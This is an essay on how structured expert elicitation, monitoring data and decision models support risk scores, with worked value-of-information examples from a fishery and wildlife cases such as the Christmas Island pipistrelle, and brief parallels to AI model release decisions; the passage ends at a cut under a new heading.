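# Structured expert judgement and monitoring data as the basis for risk scores

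## What a risk score is and what can support it

A risk score is a number, grade or label that expresses how likely a harm is, how serious it is, or both. Some scores multiply likelihood by seriousness. Regulators, companies and scientific panels use scores to rank risks, or to trigger an action when a score passes a set level. Defra's *Guidelines for Environmental Risk Assessment and Management* (2011), the UK environment department's general guidance, covers methods for estimating the probability of harm, its severity and the uncertainty about both.

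A risk score can be based on expert judgement, measurements, or both. Any of these can produce the same word or number, so readers cannot tell from the score alone how far to trust it.

### Three forms of score

The most exact form of risk score is a probability, or a frequency that serves as one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) estimated how often an accident would damage the reactor core at each of five nuclear power plants. An example chart in the study shows a mean of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor year, or about one such accident in 220,000 years of running a reactor. The study also gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles to show how uncertain the estimate is. It advises caution with any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor year, because the risk from events it left out could be much larger.

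An ordinal grade puts the thing at risk into one of several ordered categories. In 2021, experts writing for *Marine habitats and communities*, part of the recurring national report Australia State of the Environment, graded most of the country's marine habitats "good" on a scale from very good to very poor. Such a grade describes harm that has already happened, while a separate trend label (stable, deteriorating) indicates what may come. The grade still works as a risk score because managers can use it to see where action is most urgent. The categories are broad and have no fixed distance between them, which limits the arithmetic that can be done with them. According to Australia State of the Environment's *Approach*, which explains the marine chapter's method, "good" does not mean pristine, and each grade is a best estimate of a national average that nearly always hides large differences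 between regions and species. The habitat grade was also labelled "limited confidence", which is an important part of the score.

The third form is a verbal level. An AI developer might write in a system card, the report on tests and risk findings that it publishes with a model, that the model poses a "very low risk" of some catastrophe. People can easily agree on such words, partly because the words don't specify a number. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. For a harm that would kill many people, these probabilities call for quite different precautions.

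### What can stand behind a score

The weakest support for a risk score is one person's opinion, which is easy to obtain and sometimes right. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence on expert estimates of accident risk and described three advantages an expert could have over a lay person: information that others lack, an understanding of the causes, and a general skill at projecting the past into the future. All three advantages are smallest where relevant past data are scarce and nobody understands the causes well, which is often the case when someone asks for a risk score.

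A government that relies on a single expert also exposes itself to accusations of partiality. Goossens and Cooke point out in *Expert judgement* that experts disagree when uncertainty is large, and that any one expert's view will suit some interested parties and hurt others. They argue that looking for a disinterested expert would not solve this, because experts have careers and reputations to protect and would still disagree even if they had no such interests.

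The usual remedy is structured expert judgement, in which the organisers put fixed questions to several experts, take their answers separately, ask each of them to state an uncertainty, and combine the answers by a rule set in advance. Drawing out and recording the estimates is called elicitation. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, wrote guidance on it for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They divide the work among subject-matter experts, who supply the judgements, a specialist in probability, who trains them to put beliefs into numbers, and a generalist, who knows what the result is for. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, add four conditions that any such method should meet to count as scientific. Outsiders must be able to review and reproduce the result, the organisers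 must check the experts' estimates against facts, the combining rule must encourage honest answers, and nobody may judge an expert before the results are in. They do not require the experts to agree, because in their view agreement comes through science itself, which an elicitation cannot replace.

Kotra and colleagues state that elicitation only draws together what the experts already know. They add that a sound procedure does not guarantee a sound conclusion, although a careless procedure will certainly cast doubt on the conclusion.

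Two properties of an expert's answers, calibration and informativeness, matter throughout the subject. Rae and Alexander explain them with a jar of marbles. Suppose the jar holds 250, and an estimator is 90% sure that the number lies between 240 and 260. This range is a credible interval, which the estimator believes, with a stated probability, contains the true value. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the intervals contain the truth. Over many estimates, an estimator whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time is overconfident, and one whose 90% intervals contain it 99% of the time is underconfident. Informativeness is how narrow the intervals are. An interval from zero to a million marbles will nearly always contain the truth, but it is too wide to be useful.

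Each expert usually gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true value fall in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Informativeness is scored without using the true values, so, as Cooke and Goossens note, experts can make themselves look highly informative by placing their three values close together. Narrow intervals should therefore count in an expert's favour only if the expert is also well calibrated.

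Calibration can only be measured over many answers. To measure it, the organisers need seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts do not. According to Cooke and Goossens, a question suits expert judgement when theories and measurements bear on it but the quantity itself cannot be measured in practice. The related measurements can then supply the seed questions. The speed of light is unsuitable because others have already measured it to everyone's satisfaction, and the inclinations of a god are unsuitable because nobody can be an expert on them in the relevant sense.

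Monitoring data are repeated measurements of the thing at risk itself. The Reef 2050 Water Quality Improvement Plan's *Report card 2021 2022 marine monitoring methods* describes a programme that has run on Australia's Great Barrier Reef since 2005, with separate teams reporting on water quality, seagrass and coral. Because the measurements are repeated, they can show a trend, and because they come from the reef, nobody has to infer its condition from a similar place. But monitoring data cover only conditions that have already occurred, so decades of uneventful readings from a reactor would reveal little about how its core melts.

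A direct test is a trial or experiment set up to measure the effect or capability that the score is about. It can create conditions that would take years to appear in monitoring data, but it has to measure the right thing. Cooke and Goossens give the example of poisons. Toxicity to humans is measurable in principle, but for obvious reasons nobody measures it, so toxicologists test other species. Such an experiment is a direct test of harm to the animal but only indirect evidence of harm to a person. Goossens and Cooke mention a similar gap for toxic clouds, whose spread researchers can measure 1 km from the source but not, in practice, at 50 km. In both cases, someone has to judge how well the results apply to humans or to the longer distance.

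Real scores fall along a range between these kinds of support. The NESP Marine Biodiversity Hub's *Analysis and elicitation to support State of the Environment reporting* describes the evidence for Australian marine grades as a spectrum, from high-quality surveys such as long-term reef monitoring, to occasional surveys of by-catch (animals that fishers catch unintentionally), to anecdote, and finally to expert beliefs with no observations. The project began from the complaint that there was no principled way to merge evidence of such different quality.

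### Why a decision model is a separate matter

An explicit decision model is a written account of the options and of the possible consequences, probabilities and values used to choose between them. It is used to decide what to do about a score, whatever the score is based on. Suppose that engineers put the chance of a dam failing next year at 1%. The owner should probably empty the reservoir if a town lies below the dam, but perhaps not if the valley is empty and the water is precious. The probability is 1% in both cases, whether it came from sensors in the dam wall or from the judgement of five engineers.

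Defra's framework treats assessing a risk and appraising the options for managing it as separate components. NRC likewise warned that its 1990 study was not the sole basis for regulatory decisions, which also had to draw on existing requirements, cost-benefit studies and legal considerations. Mixing the two tasks is a problem because a panel may be well placed to estimate how often a valve fails but have no special standing to decide how many failures the public should accept. Rae and Alexander therefore ask for a clear line between expert estimates and value judgements.

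Weak data and a missing decision model are therefore different faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. A reef's grade may be based on twenty years of measurements, with no written rule for what to do if the grade is "poor". Conversely, an explicit decision model may use expert opinion for some of its numbers. CEBRA's *Expert judgement*, an overview from an Australian centre for research on biosecurity risk, reports that the government department the centre works with used structured elicitation to estimate inputs to a formal model for allocating resources.

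### Judgement inside data, and data inside judgement

Kotra and colleagues concede that the distinction between judgement and data is not sharp, since scientists use judgement when they choose the equations that describe a system, choose a test method and interpret the results. One of their examples is the permeability of rock, or how easily water passes through it. A few boreholes provide measurements, but they are a small sample of rock that varies a great deal, and an undiscovered fracture could change the answer. Each expert therefore gives a probability distribution for the permeability of the whole formation. That distribution is a judgement, but it would be much worse without the borehole measurements.

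Monitoring depends on judgement, because somebody must first decide which variables represent the health of a reef, and where and how often to measure them. If they choose the wrong sites, the figures can be precise but misleading. Australia State of the Environment notes that scientists and managers are still debating which variables to monitor in the sea.

Estimates of earthquake risk can depend heavily on the judgement applied to the data. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated earthquake hazard for nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore covered 69 sites, and the Institute covered 56 of them. Both put formal questions to experts. Kotra and colleagues report that the two projects used essentially the same data but produced significantly different results. A later review traced most of the difference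 to how each project had combined its experts' answers.

Although the line between judgement and measurement is blurred, Kotra and colleagues want the two kept distinct. They also want judgement used only after the people responsible have considered other means of getting the information and found them impractical. They worry that a developer might use elicitation as an excuse not to gather data it could have had. When judging a score, it is therefore useful to ask how much of it would change if different people had made the choices.

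### Where structured elicitation came from

The method grew out of nuclear safety, where severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their rate by counting them. In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first estimate of the probabilities and consequences of severe accidents at commercial nuclear plants. Its analysts worked out how an accident could unfold step by step and assigned a probability to each step. They had no data for many of the steps, and Goossens and Cooke describe the study as the first to make extensive use of expert judgement to fill such gaps. The study found that severe accidents were more likely than people had believed, but that their consequences outside the plant were smaller than believed.

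The Lewis Committee report, a critical peer review of the 1975 study, made NRC staff more cautious about using probabilistic analysis. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, both major investigations urged NRC to use it more. One of the main complaints about the 1975 study had been that it did not quantify its uncertainty, and NRC responded with *Severe Accident Risks*, better known as NUREG-1150. For questions with little or no operating experience to draw on, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts and collected their estimates through a formal procedure. The first draft, in 1987, drew some 800 pages of public comment. After peer reviewers criticised it, NRC tightened the elicitation into nine defined steps for the final version of 1990.

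NUREG-1150 gave every expert the same weight and used questions with known answers only for practice. From the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, used such questions, called seed questions, to test experts. He treated each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and tested it with seed questions from the expert's own field. A joint European and American study of the consequences of reactor accidents, which ran from 1990 to 1999, combined the two approaches and led to a manual, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999). By 2008 the Delft records covered 45 panels and 521 experts, and the largest group of estimates concerned volcanoes and dams. The method was by then used outside the nuclear field, though still mostly where the event of interest is rare or hard to observe.

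### The two fields of application

Environmental assessment is the older of the two fields considered here. Government agencies commission the scores and scientists supply them. More than 200 experts took part in the marine chapter of Australia's 2021 report. The organisers sent assessors a template and a key for assigning grades, and other experts reviewed the drafts. The grades cover the condition of habitats and species, the pressures on them and the effectiveness of management, and they help governments decide what to protect and where to spend. Data are missing mainly because the sea is large and surveys are expensive. An earlier marine assessment from Australia State of the Environment, covering the years after 2011, stated that trends in many habitats and species groups remained unclear. The 2021 report still graded shallow inshore habitats other than reefs as good in most regions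 "based on expert knowledge". The choice of experts can affect the grades. Traditional Owners, the Indigenous custodians of the coasts and seas, most often graded marine habitats poor and deteriorating, although they may have been grading smaller areas.

The other field is the release of AI models. Staff at the companies that build the models, sometimes with outside specialists, score how likely a model is to help someone do serious harm or to cause it by its own actions. The company then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Some companies have tied that decision to capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A new model has no record of use in the world, and the harms that cause most concern have seldom or never happened, and nobody is allowed to stage them as a test. But before it decides, the developer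 can set the model tasks and measure the results as often as it likes, which no one can do with a melting reactor core or an ocean. People again have to judge how closely those tasks resemble the harm.

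## Deciding on expert ratings now or waiting for data

A manager who has expert ratings but few measurements can act on the ratings now or collect data first. Harm may continue while the data come in, so waiting is not necessarily the more careful choice. To decide, the manager can ask whether any data could change the decision, whether the data could arrive in time, what would be lost by waiting, and whether the decision is reversible. Asking in this order saves work, because nobody needs to estimate the losses from waiting for data that would make no difference or come too late.

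In an invented example, a fishery's nets drag across a seabed habitat. Experts put the chance that the habitat is declining at 0.3. Closing the fishery costs $4 million whether or not the habitat is declining. Leaving it open costs $10 million if the habitat is declining, because fishing will then destroy it, and nothing otherwise.

### Could any data change the decision?

Leaving the fishery open has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and closing it costs 4. On the experts' figure alone, the manager should leave it open. If p is the probability of decline, the two options have the same expected cost when 10p = 4, so p = 0.4. This is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. In any choice of this form, it equals the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

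The threshold depends on values as well as facts. If the manager valued the loss of the habitat at 14 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 4/14, or about 0.29, and the same rating of 0.3 would justify closing the fishery. When people disagree mainly about what the habitat is worth, a seabed survey will not resolve the disagreement.

Value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if data are gathered first. It is easiest to calculate for perfect data. Suppose the manager could learn for certain whether the habitat is declining. There is a 0.3 chance that it is, in which case the manager closes the fishery at a cost of 4. Otherwise, the fishery stays open at no cost. The expected cost is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 3 without the information, so perfect information is worth 1.8. No real survey can be worth more than that, so the manager can reject one that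 costs 2, however accurate it is.

Real surveys make mistakes. Suppose one is available with a sensitivity of 0.8, which means that it detects 80% of real declines, and a specificity of 0.9, which means that it correctly finds no decline in 90% of the habitats that are not declining. In the other 10% it raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of decline after each result. It is easiest to follow with 100 habitats that each have a 0.3 chance of decline. About 30 are declining, and the survey is positive for 24 of them. Of the 70 that are not declining, it is wrongly positive for 7. So 24 of the 31 positive results are correct:

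P(declining, given a positive result) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The remaining 69 results are negative, and 6 of them come from declining habitats, so a negative result lowers the probability of decline to 6/69, or about 0.09.

A positive result raises the probability above the threshold of 0.4, so the manager closes the fishery at a cost of 4. After a negative result, the manager leaves it open, at an expected cost of 0.87. Weighting these costs by the probability of each result gives an expected cost of 0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 0.87 = 1.84. The expected cost without the survey is 3, so the survey is worth 3 − 1.84 = 1.16 before subtracting the cost of running it.

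The survey has value only because its result might change what the manager does. If the experts had put the probability of decline at 0.05, a positive result would raise it only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30, which is still below 0.4. The manager would leave the fishery open after either result, so the survey would have no value for this decision. With these costs and error rates, the survey has value only if the starting probability is between about 0.08 and 0.75. Above that range, the manager would close the fishery after either result.

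Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, work through a similar case for a hypothetical threatened frog. Managers could move 50 frogs to a new site, but the site might contain the chytrid fungus, which has wiped out amphibian populations around the world. If they do nothing, they expect to have 100 frogs after ten years. If they move the frogs, they expect 135 if the site is clean and 55 if it is infected. With a 0.5 chance of infection, moving them gives an average of 95 frogs, so the managers should do nothing. Knowing for certain whether the site is infected would raise the expected number of frogs by 17.5. One skin test on an amphibian at the new site, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.94, would raise it by 10.4. The test would have no value if the starting probability of infection were below 0.06 or above 0.74. It would be most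 valuable at 0.43, very close to the probability at which the two options give the same expected number of frogs.

Anyone who repeats such a calculation should check that they haven't swapped the false-positive and false-negative rates. Canessa and colleagues get their arithmetic right, but in one sentence they give 27% as the false-positive rate when it is the false-negative rate. For the fishery, the same mistake would mean reporting a 20% chance of missing a decline as a 20% chance of a false alarm.

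Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues note in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* that value-of-information studies frequently find that further data would not improve results much, contrary to what many ecologists and managers believe. Kenup (2024), in *Applying Structured Decision Making for Large-Scale Wildlife Management Programmes*, found something similar when studying the release of a threatened parrot and a threatened duck in a New Zealand national park. Monitoring reduced uncertainty, but beyond a certain point the reduction no longer changed which action was best.

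Calculating whether to wait for data requires its own inputs, and experts often have to supply those too. *Dataset for manuscript* (Nicol, 2017) contains six experts' estimates for a freshwater case, which the accompanying study used to set priorities for monitoring and management. For the fishery, someone would have to estimate the survey's error rates before it began. The result is therefore no more certain than the judgements used to calculate it, although the calculation does make them visible.

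### Could the data arrive in time?

The fishery example optimistically assumed that the survey would give its result immediately and have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. This chance, called statistical power, is often much lower for wild populations.

Counts of animals vary from survey to survey because observers miss some animals and the animals move around, which makes a slow decline hard to detect. Suppose a population is halving every 15 years, a fall of about 4.5% a year. Researchers survey it twice, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 20%. If the surveys are five years apart, the population will have fallen by about a fifth, but a conventional statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the fall only about one time in five. If the surveys are 15 years apart, the test would detect the decline about four times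 in five, but half the animals would be gone.

Taylor, Martinez and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals*, called a 50% fall in 15 years "precipitous" because a population that had fallen so far could be classified as depleted under the US Marine Mammal Protection Act. They examined whether scientists could detect such a fall with recent levels of survey effort. The National Academies' *Approaches to Understanding the Cumulative Effects of Stressors on Marine Mammals* (2017) cites their review and concludes that the ability to detect any but the most drastic trends is often limited. Trends are hard to detect in widely scattered animals because numbers vary so much from place to place that counts are imprecise, and in rare or hard-to-see animals because observers record so few of them.

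Similar delays occur on land and in fresh water. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, examined 822 vertebrate populations and found that 72% needed at least ten years of continuous monitoring to detect a trend with high statistical power. A manager who has to decide this year can use such a trend only if monitoring began at least a decade ago.

Low power also reduces the value of a survey that arrives on time. Suppose the seabed survey detected only 20% of real declines and raised a false alarm in 5% of healthy habitats. A negative result, by far the more common outcome, would lower the probability of decline only from 0.30 to 0.27, and the value of the survey would fall from 1.16 to 0.22. A report that such a survey "found no significant decline" can therefore reassure a manager more than it should, because the probability of decline is almost the same as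 in the experts' rating.

A record of trials in which nothing went wrong raises a related problem. If an event has probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p, the highest value still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule, which they credit to the Canadian statistician James Hanley. After 30 clean trials, the bound is still about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

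Surgeons had been reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

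The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situation of concern. Thirty trawls over the same patch of sand provide little evidence about trawling on coral, and 30 attempts by an AI model at nearly the same task have a similar weakness.

However, 3/n is an upper bound, and the risk may be far below it. Prior knowledge can lower the estimate considerably. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had a serious reaction, so 3/n gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But before seeing these patients, a doctor might reasonably have expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and been 95%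 sure that its risk was below 0.75%. Combining this expectation with the 167 cases by Bayes' rule gives an average risk of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

Most of the improvement from 1.8% to 0.11% comes from the doctor's prior belief, so it is only as reliable as that belief. If the new agent works differently from the old one, the old one's record may be a poor guide. Analysts cannot avoid this problem by starting from a supposedly neutral prior, because when the data contain no events, the result still depends much on their judgement in choosing one. Winkler and colleagues tried several that statisticians commonly use, and for the same 167 patients the upper bound ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

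Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in a decision as if it were the best estimate. They became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test raised a false alarm. It was about 5% with the average of a distribution based on everything known about the test, but the rule's upper bound for false alarms, which seemed cautious, made it look lower, at below 2%.

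They recommend being "candid" instead of "conservative", which means using all the available knowledge and reporting the whole range of uncertainty. For the fishery, the experts should give the probability of decline they actually believe, even if they care deeply about the habitat. Caution belongs in the judgement of how bad it would be to lose the habitat, where others can see and dispute it. If an expert who believes the probability is 0.3 reports 0.5 to be safe, the manager will close the fishery without knowing that the caution came from the expert.

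### What does waiting cost?

So far we have assumed that the seabed survey is free and instant. Suppose instead that it costs 0.5 and takes a year, during which the fishery stays open. If the habitat is declining, a manager who closes the fishery after a positive result does so a year late, when some of the habitat has already been lost. Call the extra loss from this delay d.

The manager incurs d only if the habitat is declining and the survey detects it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the survey misses the decline, the loss of 10 already includes the damage. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 1.84 + 0.5 + 0.24d. When d is 2, this is 2.82, which is less than the expected loss of 3 from leaving the fishery open without a survey, so waiting is better. When d is 3, it is 3.06, so waiting is worse. The two options are equal when d is 2.75.

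The margins are small, as is common when the starting probability is near the threshold. A manager who cannot say whether d is nearer 2 or 3 will therefore lose little by making the wrong choice. If a year's delay would cause a loss of 8, deciding at once using the experts' rating is clearly better.

The best immediate decision may be to take no protective action. At a rating of 0.3, the manager should leave the fishery open, even though delay would be expensive if the habitat were declining. If the experts had said 0.5, closing the fishery would cost 4 and leaving it open would cost 5, so the manager should close it. Urgency is a reason to use the existing rating, but whether to close the fishery depends on whether that rating is above the threshold.

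Waiting for data also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as taking scientists and staff away from other work to run surveys. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, point out that collecting new data can be slow and expensive, with no guarantee of a better decision. *When to Monitor and When to Act*, which extends value-of-information methods to several sites under a limited budget, notes that every decision carries risk, including the decision to monitor.

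### Is the decision reversible?

The manager could also close the fishery now, run the survey, and reopen if the result is negative. Suppose the closure cost of 4 is spread evenly over eight years, so that each closed year costs 0.5. After a positive result, the fishery stays closed at a total cost of 4. After a negative result, it reopens; the manager has lost 0.5 and still faces the risk that the survey missed a real decline. The expected cost, including the survey, is 0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.5, or about 2.69. This excludes the loss d because the closure protects a declining habitat during the survey year.

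| Option | Expected cost if d = 2 | Expected cost if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the fishery, no survey | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Leave it open, no survey | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Leave it open during the survey, then decide | 2.82 | 3.06 |
| Close it during the survey, reopen if negative | 2.69 | 2.69 |

A temporary closure has the lowest cost in both columns. At d = 3, waiting for data is worthwhile if the fishery is closed in the meantime, but not if it stays open. This depends on the closure being reversible. If the fleet sold its boats during the closed year, much of the cost would remain after the fishery reopened. With the other figures unchanged, a temporary closure is better than leaving the fishery open without a survey only if the closed year costs less than about 0.96.

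Decision-makers should generally look for a reversible action to take while the data come in. A rating may be good enough to justify a reversible step but too weak to justify a permanent one. A closed fishery can usually reopen, but a damaged, slow-growing habitat may not recover within anyone's planning period. Similarly, a company that offers an AI model only through its own servers can withdraw it, but once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

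### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, became extinct in 2009 while scientists were monitoring it. It lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. In *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) reconstructed what happened from published work, official documents, interviews and their own experience.

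The bat was still common in 1984. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and in 2001 the Australian government listed it as endangered. Scientists monitored it intensively from 2004. By 2006 they had found that numbers had fallen by more than 80% between 1994 and 2005, and the government changed the bat's status to critically endangered. The government's scientific committee advised that "radical conservation action may be required", possibly including captive breeding. Scientists who worked on the bat urged the minister to capture the remaining animals at once.

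Nobody knew why the bats were dying. Invasive species had probably played a part, and perhaps disease. This was a good reason for research, but the decision to capture some bats depended little on the answer, because a captive population would be useful whatever the cause was. In January 2009, with perhaps 20 bats left, an investigation found that enough was known to try captive breeding. People had kept related species for over 40 years. Scientists warned that the bat would be extinct by June unless the rescue began immediately. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species first, and in February set up an expert group to review threats to the island's wildlife. The group recommended capture in an interim report on 28 June, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August the rescuers detected a single bat but could not catch it, and they recorded its last call on the 26th.

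Martin and colleagues list four options the government had in 2006: start captive breeding, continue to study and manage the threats, openly choose to spend the money on other species, or put off the decision. They conclude that it in effect put off the decision and that the bat was "monitored to extinction". They also concede that the bat might have died out anyway, because captive breeding can fail and some of the rescued animals might have died in the attempt.

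By 2006, the answers to the four questions would have favoured capture. The decline was already clear, so another year of counts was unlikely to justify leaving the bats in the wild. Research into the cause might have helped a later release, but it was unlikely to finish before the bats were gone. Waiting risked losing the entire species, whereas keepers could at least partly reverse capture by releasing the surviving bats.

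Without monitoring, nobody would have known that the bat was in trouble, so the monitoring was not to blame. Martin and colleagues compare the case with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species with few survivors and poorly understood threats. Scientists had monitored the parrot systematically since 1990, and in March 2010 an analysis of the records showed that it would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team, which included scientists and government agencies, decided to strengthen the captive population and began work within a day. During the next breeding season, the team took 21 more young birds into captivity. The parrot's future was still uncertain, and earlier releases of 264 captive-bred birds had failed to establish a new wild population, but the team could still try again.

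The parrot had advantages that the bat lacked. A captive population had existed since 1986, so the team was expanding a programme that already worked. The responsible people received evidence of decline in both cases, but only the parrot had a group with the right knowledge that could act on it. Tara Martin told Mongabay, in *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012), that monitoring must be linked to decisions and that institutions must be accountable for them. One way to make that link is to write down, before monitoring begins, which result will trigger which action and who must take it.

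Lindenmayer (2013) found cases like the pipistrelle's in a review of 34 examples of extinction. Eight of the species had management or conservation plans beforehand, many of which seem to have come too late to work. In 14 of the 34, the cause of extinction remained unknown, so waiting until scientists understand the cause would often mean waiting until the species is gone. Because the review covers only extinctions, it cannot show how often managers were right to wait for data.

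### When experience makes a rating trustworthy

Every calculation about the fishery started from the experts' figure of 0.3. If that figure is badly wrong, the manager may choose the wrong action and may also misjudge whether a survey is worthwhile. Overconfident experts can make a survey seem unnecessary even when its data would correct their estimate. For example, if they say 0.05 when the evidence would support 0.2, the survey appears worthless, but at 0.2 it is worth 0.64.

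In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who use it well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment in which observable cues are reliably connected to what happens next. It also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback, so that people can learn those connections.

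Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of warning signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. People who try to pick underpriced shares or forecast politics over many years do not meet the conditions, because the patterns are too weak or the answers come too late. An expert may also be good at one task and poor at a related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail.

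Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is limited and repetitive. Ten experts who have all read the same two old surveys may agree confidently and still know only what was in those surveys. It is safer to ask how regular the patterns behind a judgement are and how the expert could have learned them.

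Their paper is about quick intuition and doesn't cover marine habitats or AI. An expert in a structured elicitation has time to reason, but that reasoning still draws on experience, so the conditions are a useful check in both fields.

A scientist who surveys the same reef every year meets the conditions fairly well when forecasting next year's coral cover. Hemming and colleagues could test participants' forecasts of water temperature, the density of coral-eating starfish and other measures on the Great Barrier Reef because monitoring programmes would soon measure the outcomes. A scientist predicting whether closing a fishery will restore a deep seabed meets the conditions much less well. The effect may take decades, storms and warming may hide it, and few scientists will see enough closures to learn a pattern. *Tools for risk assessment under uncertainty* (2020), a review from NIWA, New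 Zealand's national water and atmosphere institute, makes a similar distinction between familiar, recurring hazards, which people can estimate from past events, and new or rare hazards, for which they rely heavily on experts whose assessments are difficult to validate.

For AI models, whether the conditions hold also depends on the question. Staff who give models hundreds of programming tasks see the results within hours and can learn to predict which tasks the next model will complete. They get hardly any feedback on whether a released model will help someone carry out a rare and serious attack. Such attacks may never occur, and if one does, investigators may not discover that a model helped. Models also change quickly, so a pattern learned from one may not hold for its successor. Someone with an excellent record on the programming tasks could reasonably feel expert on both questions while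 being expert only on the first.

Rae and Alexander point out that experts have the least advantage where past data are scarce, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use ratings in place of data. Part of the reason is that experts learn from quick, clear feedback, which usually comes from measurement. A rating made without much data can still be useful, because a manager who must decide today needs some probability, and informed people may well provide a better one than anybody else. But the manager should put less weight on the exact figure and prefer actions that still make sense if it is wrong by a good margin.

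A simple formula is sometimes a better choice than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the judgement of professionals with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in only eight. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. But building one requires a set of similar past cases with measured outcomes. A fisheries agency might have these for trawling on sandy seabeds, but nobody has them for a harm that has never occurred.

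### When "no time for data" becomes a habit

The pipistrelle case shows the danger of waiting too long for data. An organisation can also make the opposite mistake of relying on expert ratings every time, because a decision is always due before the data could arrive. Elicitation then becomes an excuse for not collecting data, as Kotra and colleagues feared.

An urgent decision is a reason to use ratings this year, but not a reason to lack data next year. Suppose a decision about a neighbouring fishery, with the same costs and the same rating of 0.3, is due in twelve months. If the manager starts the survey there now, the result will be ready in time and there will be no loss from delay, so the survey is worth 1.16 − 0.5 = 0.66, whatever the value of d. If the manager waits until the decision is due, there will again be no time for a survey.

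A calculation for a single decision can also undervalue data, because the same survey may help with later decisions or reveal something nobody thought to ask about. *When to Monitor and When to Act* acknowledges that its method cannot account for the value of discovering unknown threats. The fishery example considered only whether the habitat was declining. Divers might find an invasive species that is killing the habitat regardless of fishing, in which case closing the fishery would achieve little. The chance of such discoveries is a fair reason for some routine monitoring even where the formula gives it no value. Taken too far, the same reasoning would justify any survey, so an agency might give such monitoring a fixed share of its budget and not delay urgent decisions for it.

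Ratings also tend to stay in use longer than people intend. Hemming and colleagues object to treating expert judgement as a "quick fix" until measurements are available, because decision-makers often use it as they would data, and in many cases never replace it. They conclude that experts' estimates need the same care as measurements from the start, including stated uncertainty and a repeatable method. A rating made in a hurry should therefore carry a review deadline and a note of the measurement that would change the decision. If the deadline keeps passing and nobody has begun to collect that measurement, lack of time no longer justifies relying on the hurried rating.

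## Asking experts for ratings

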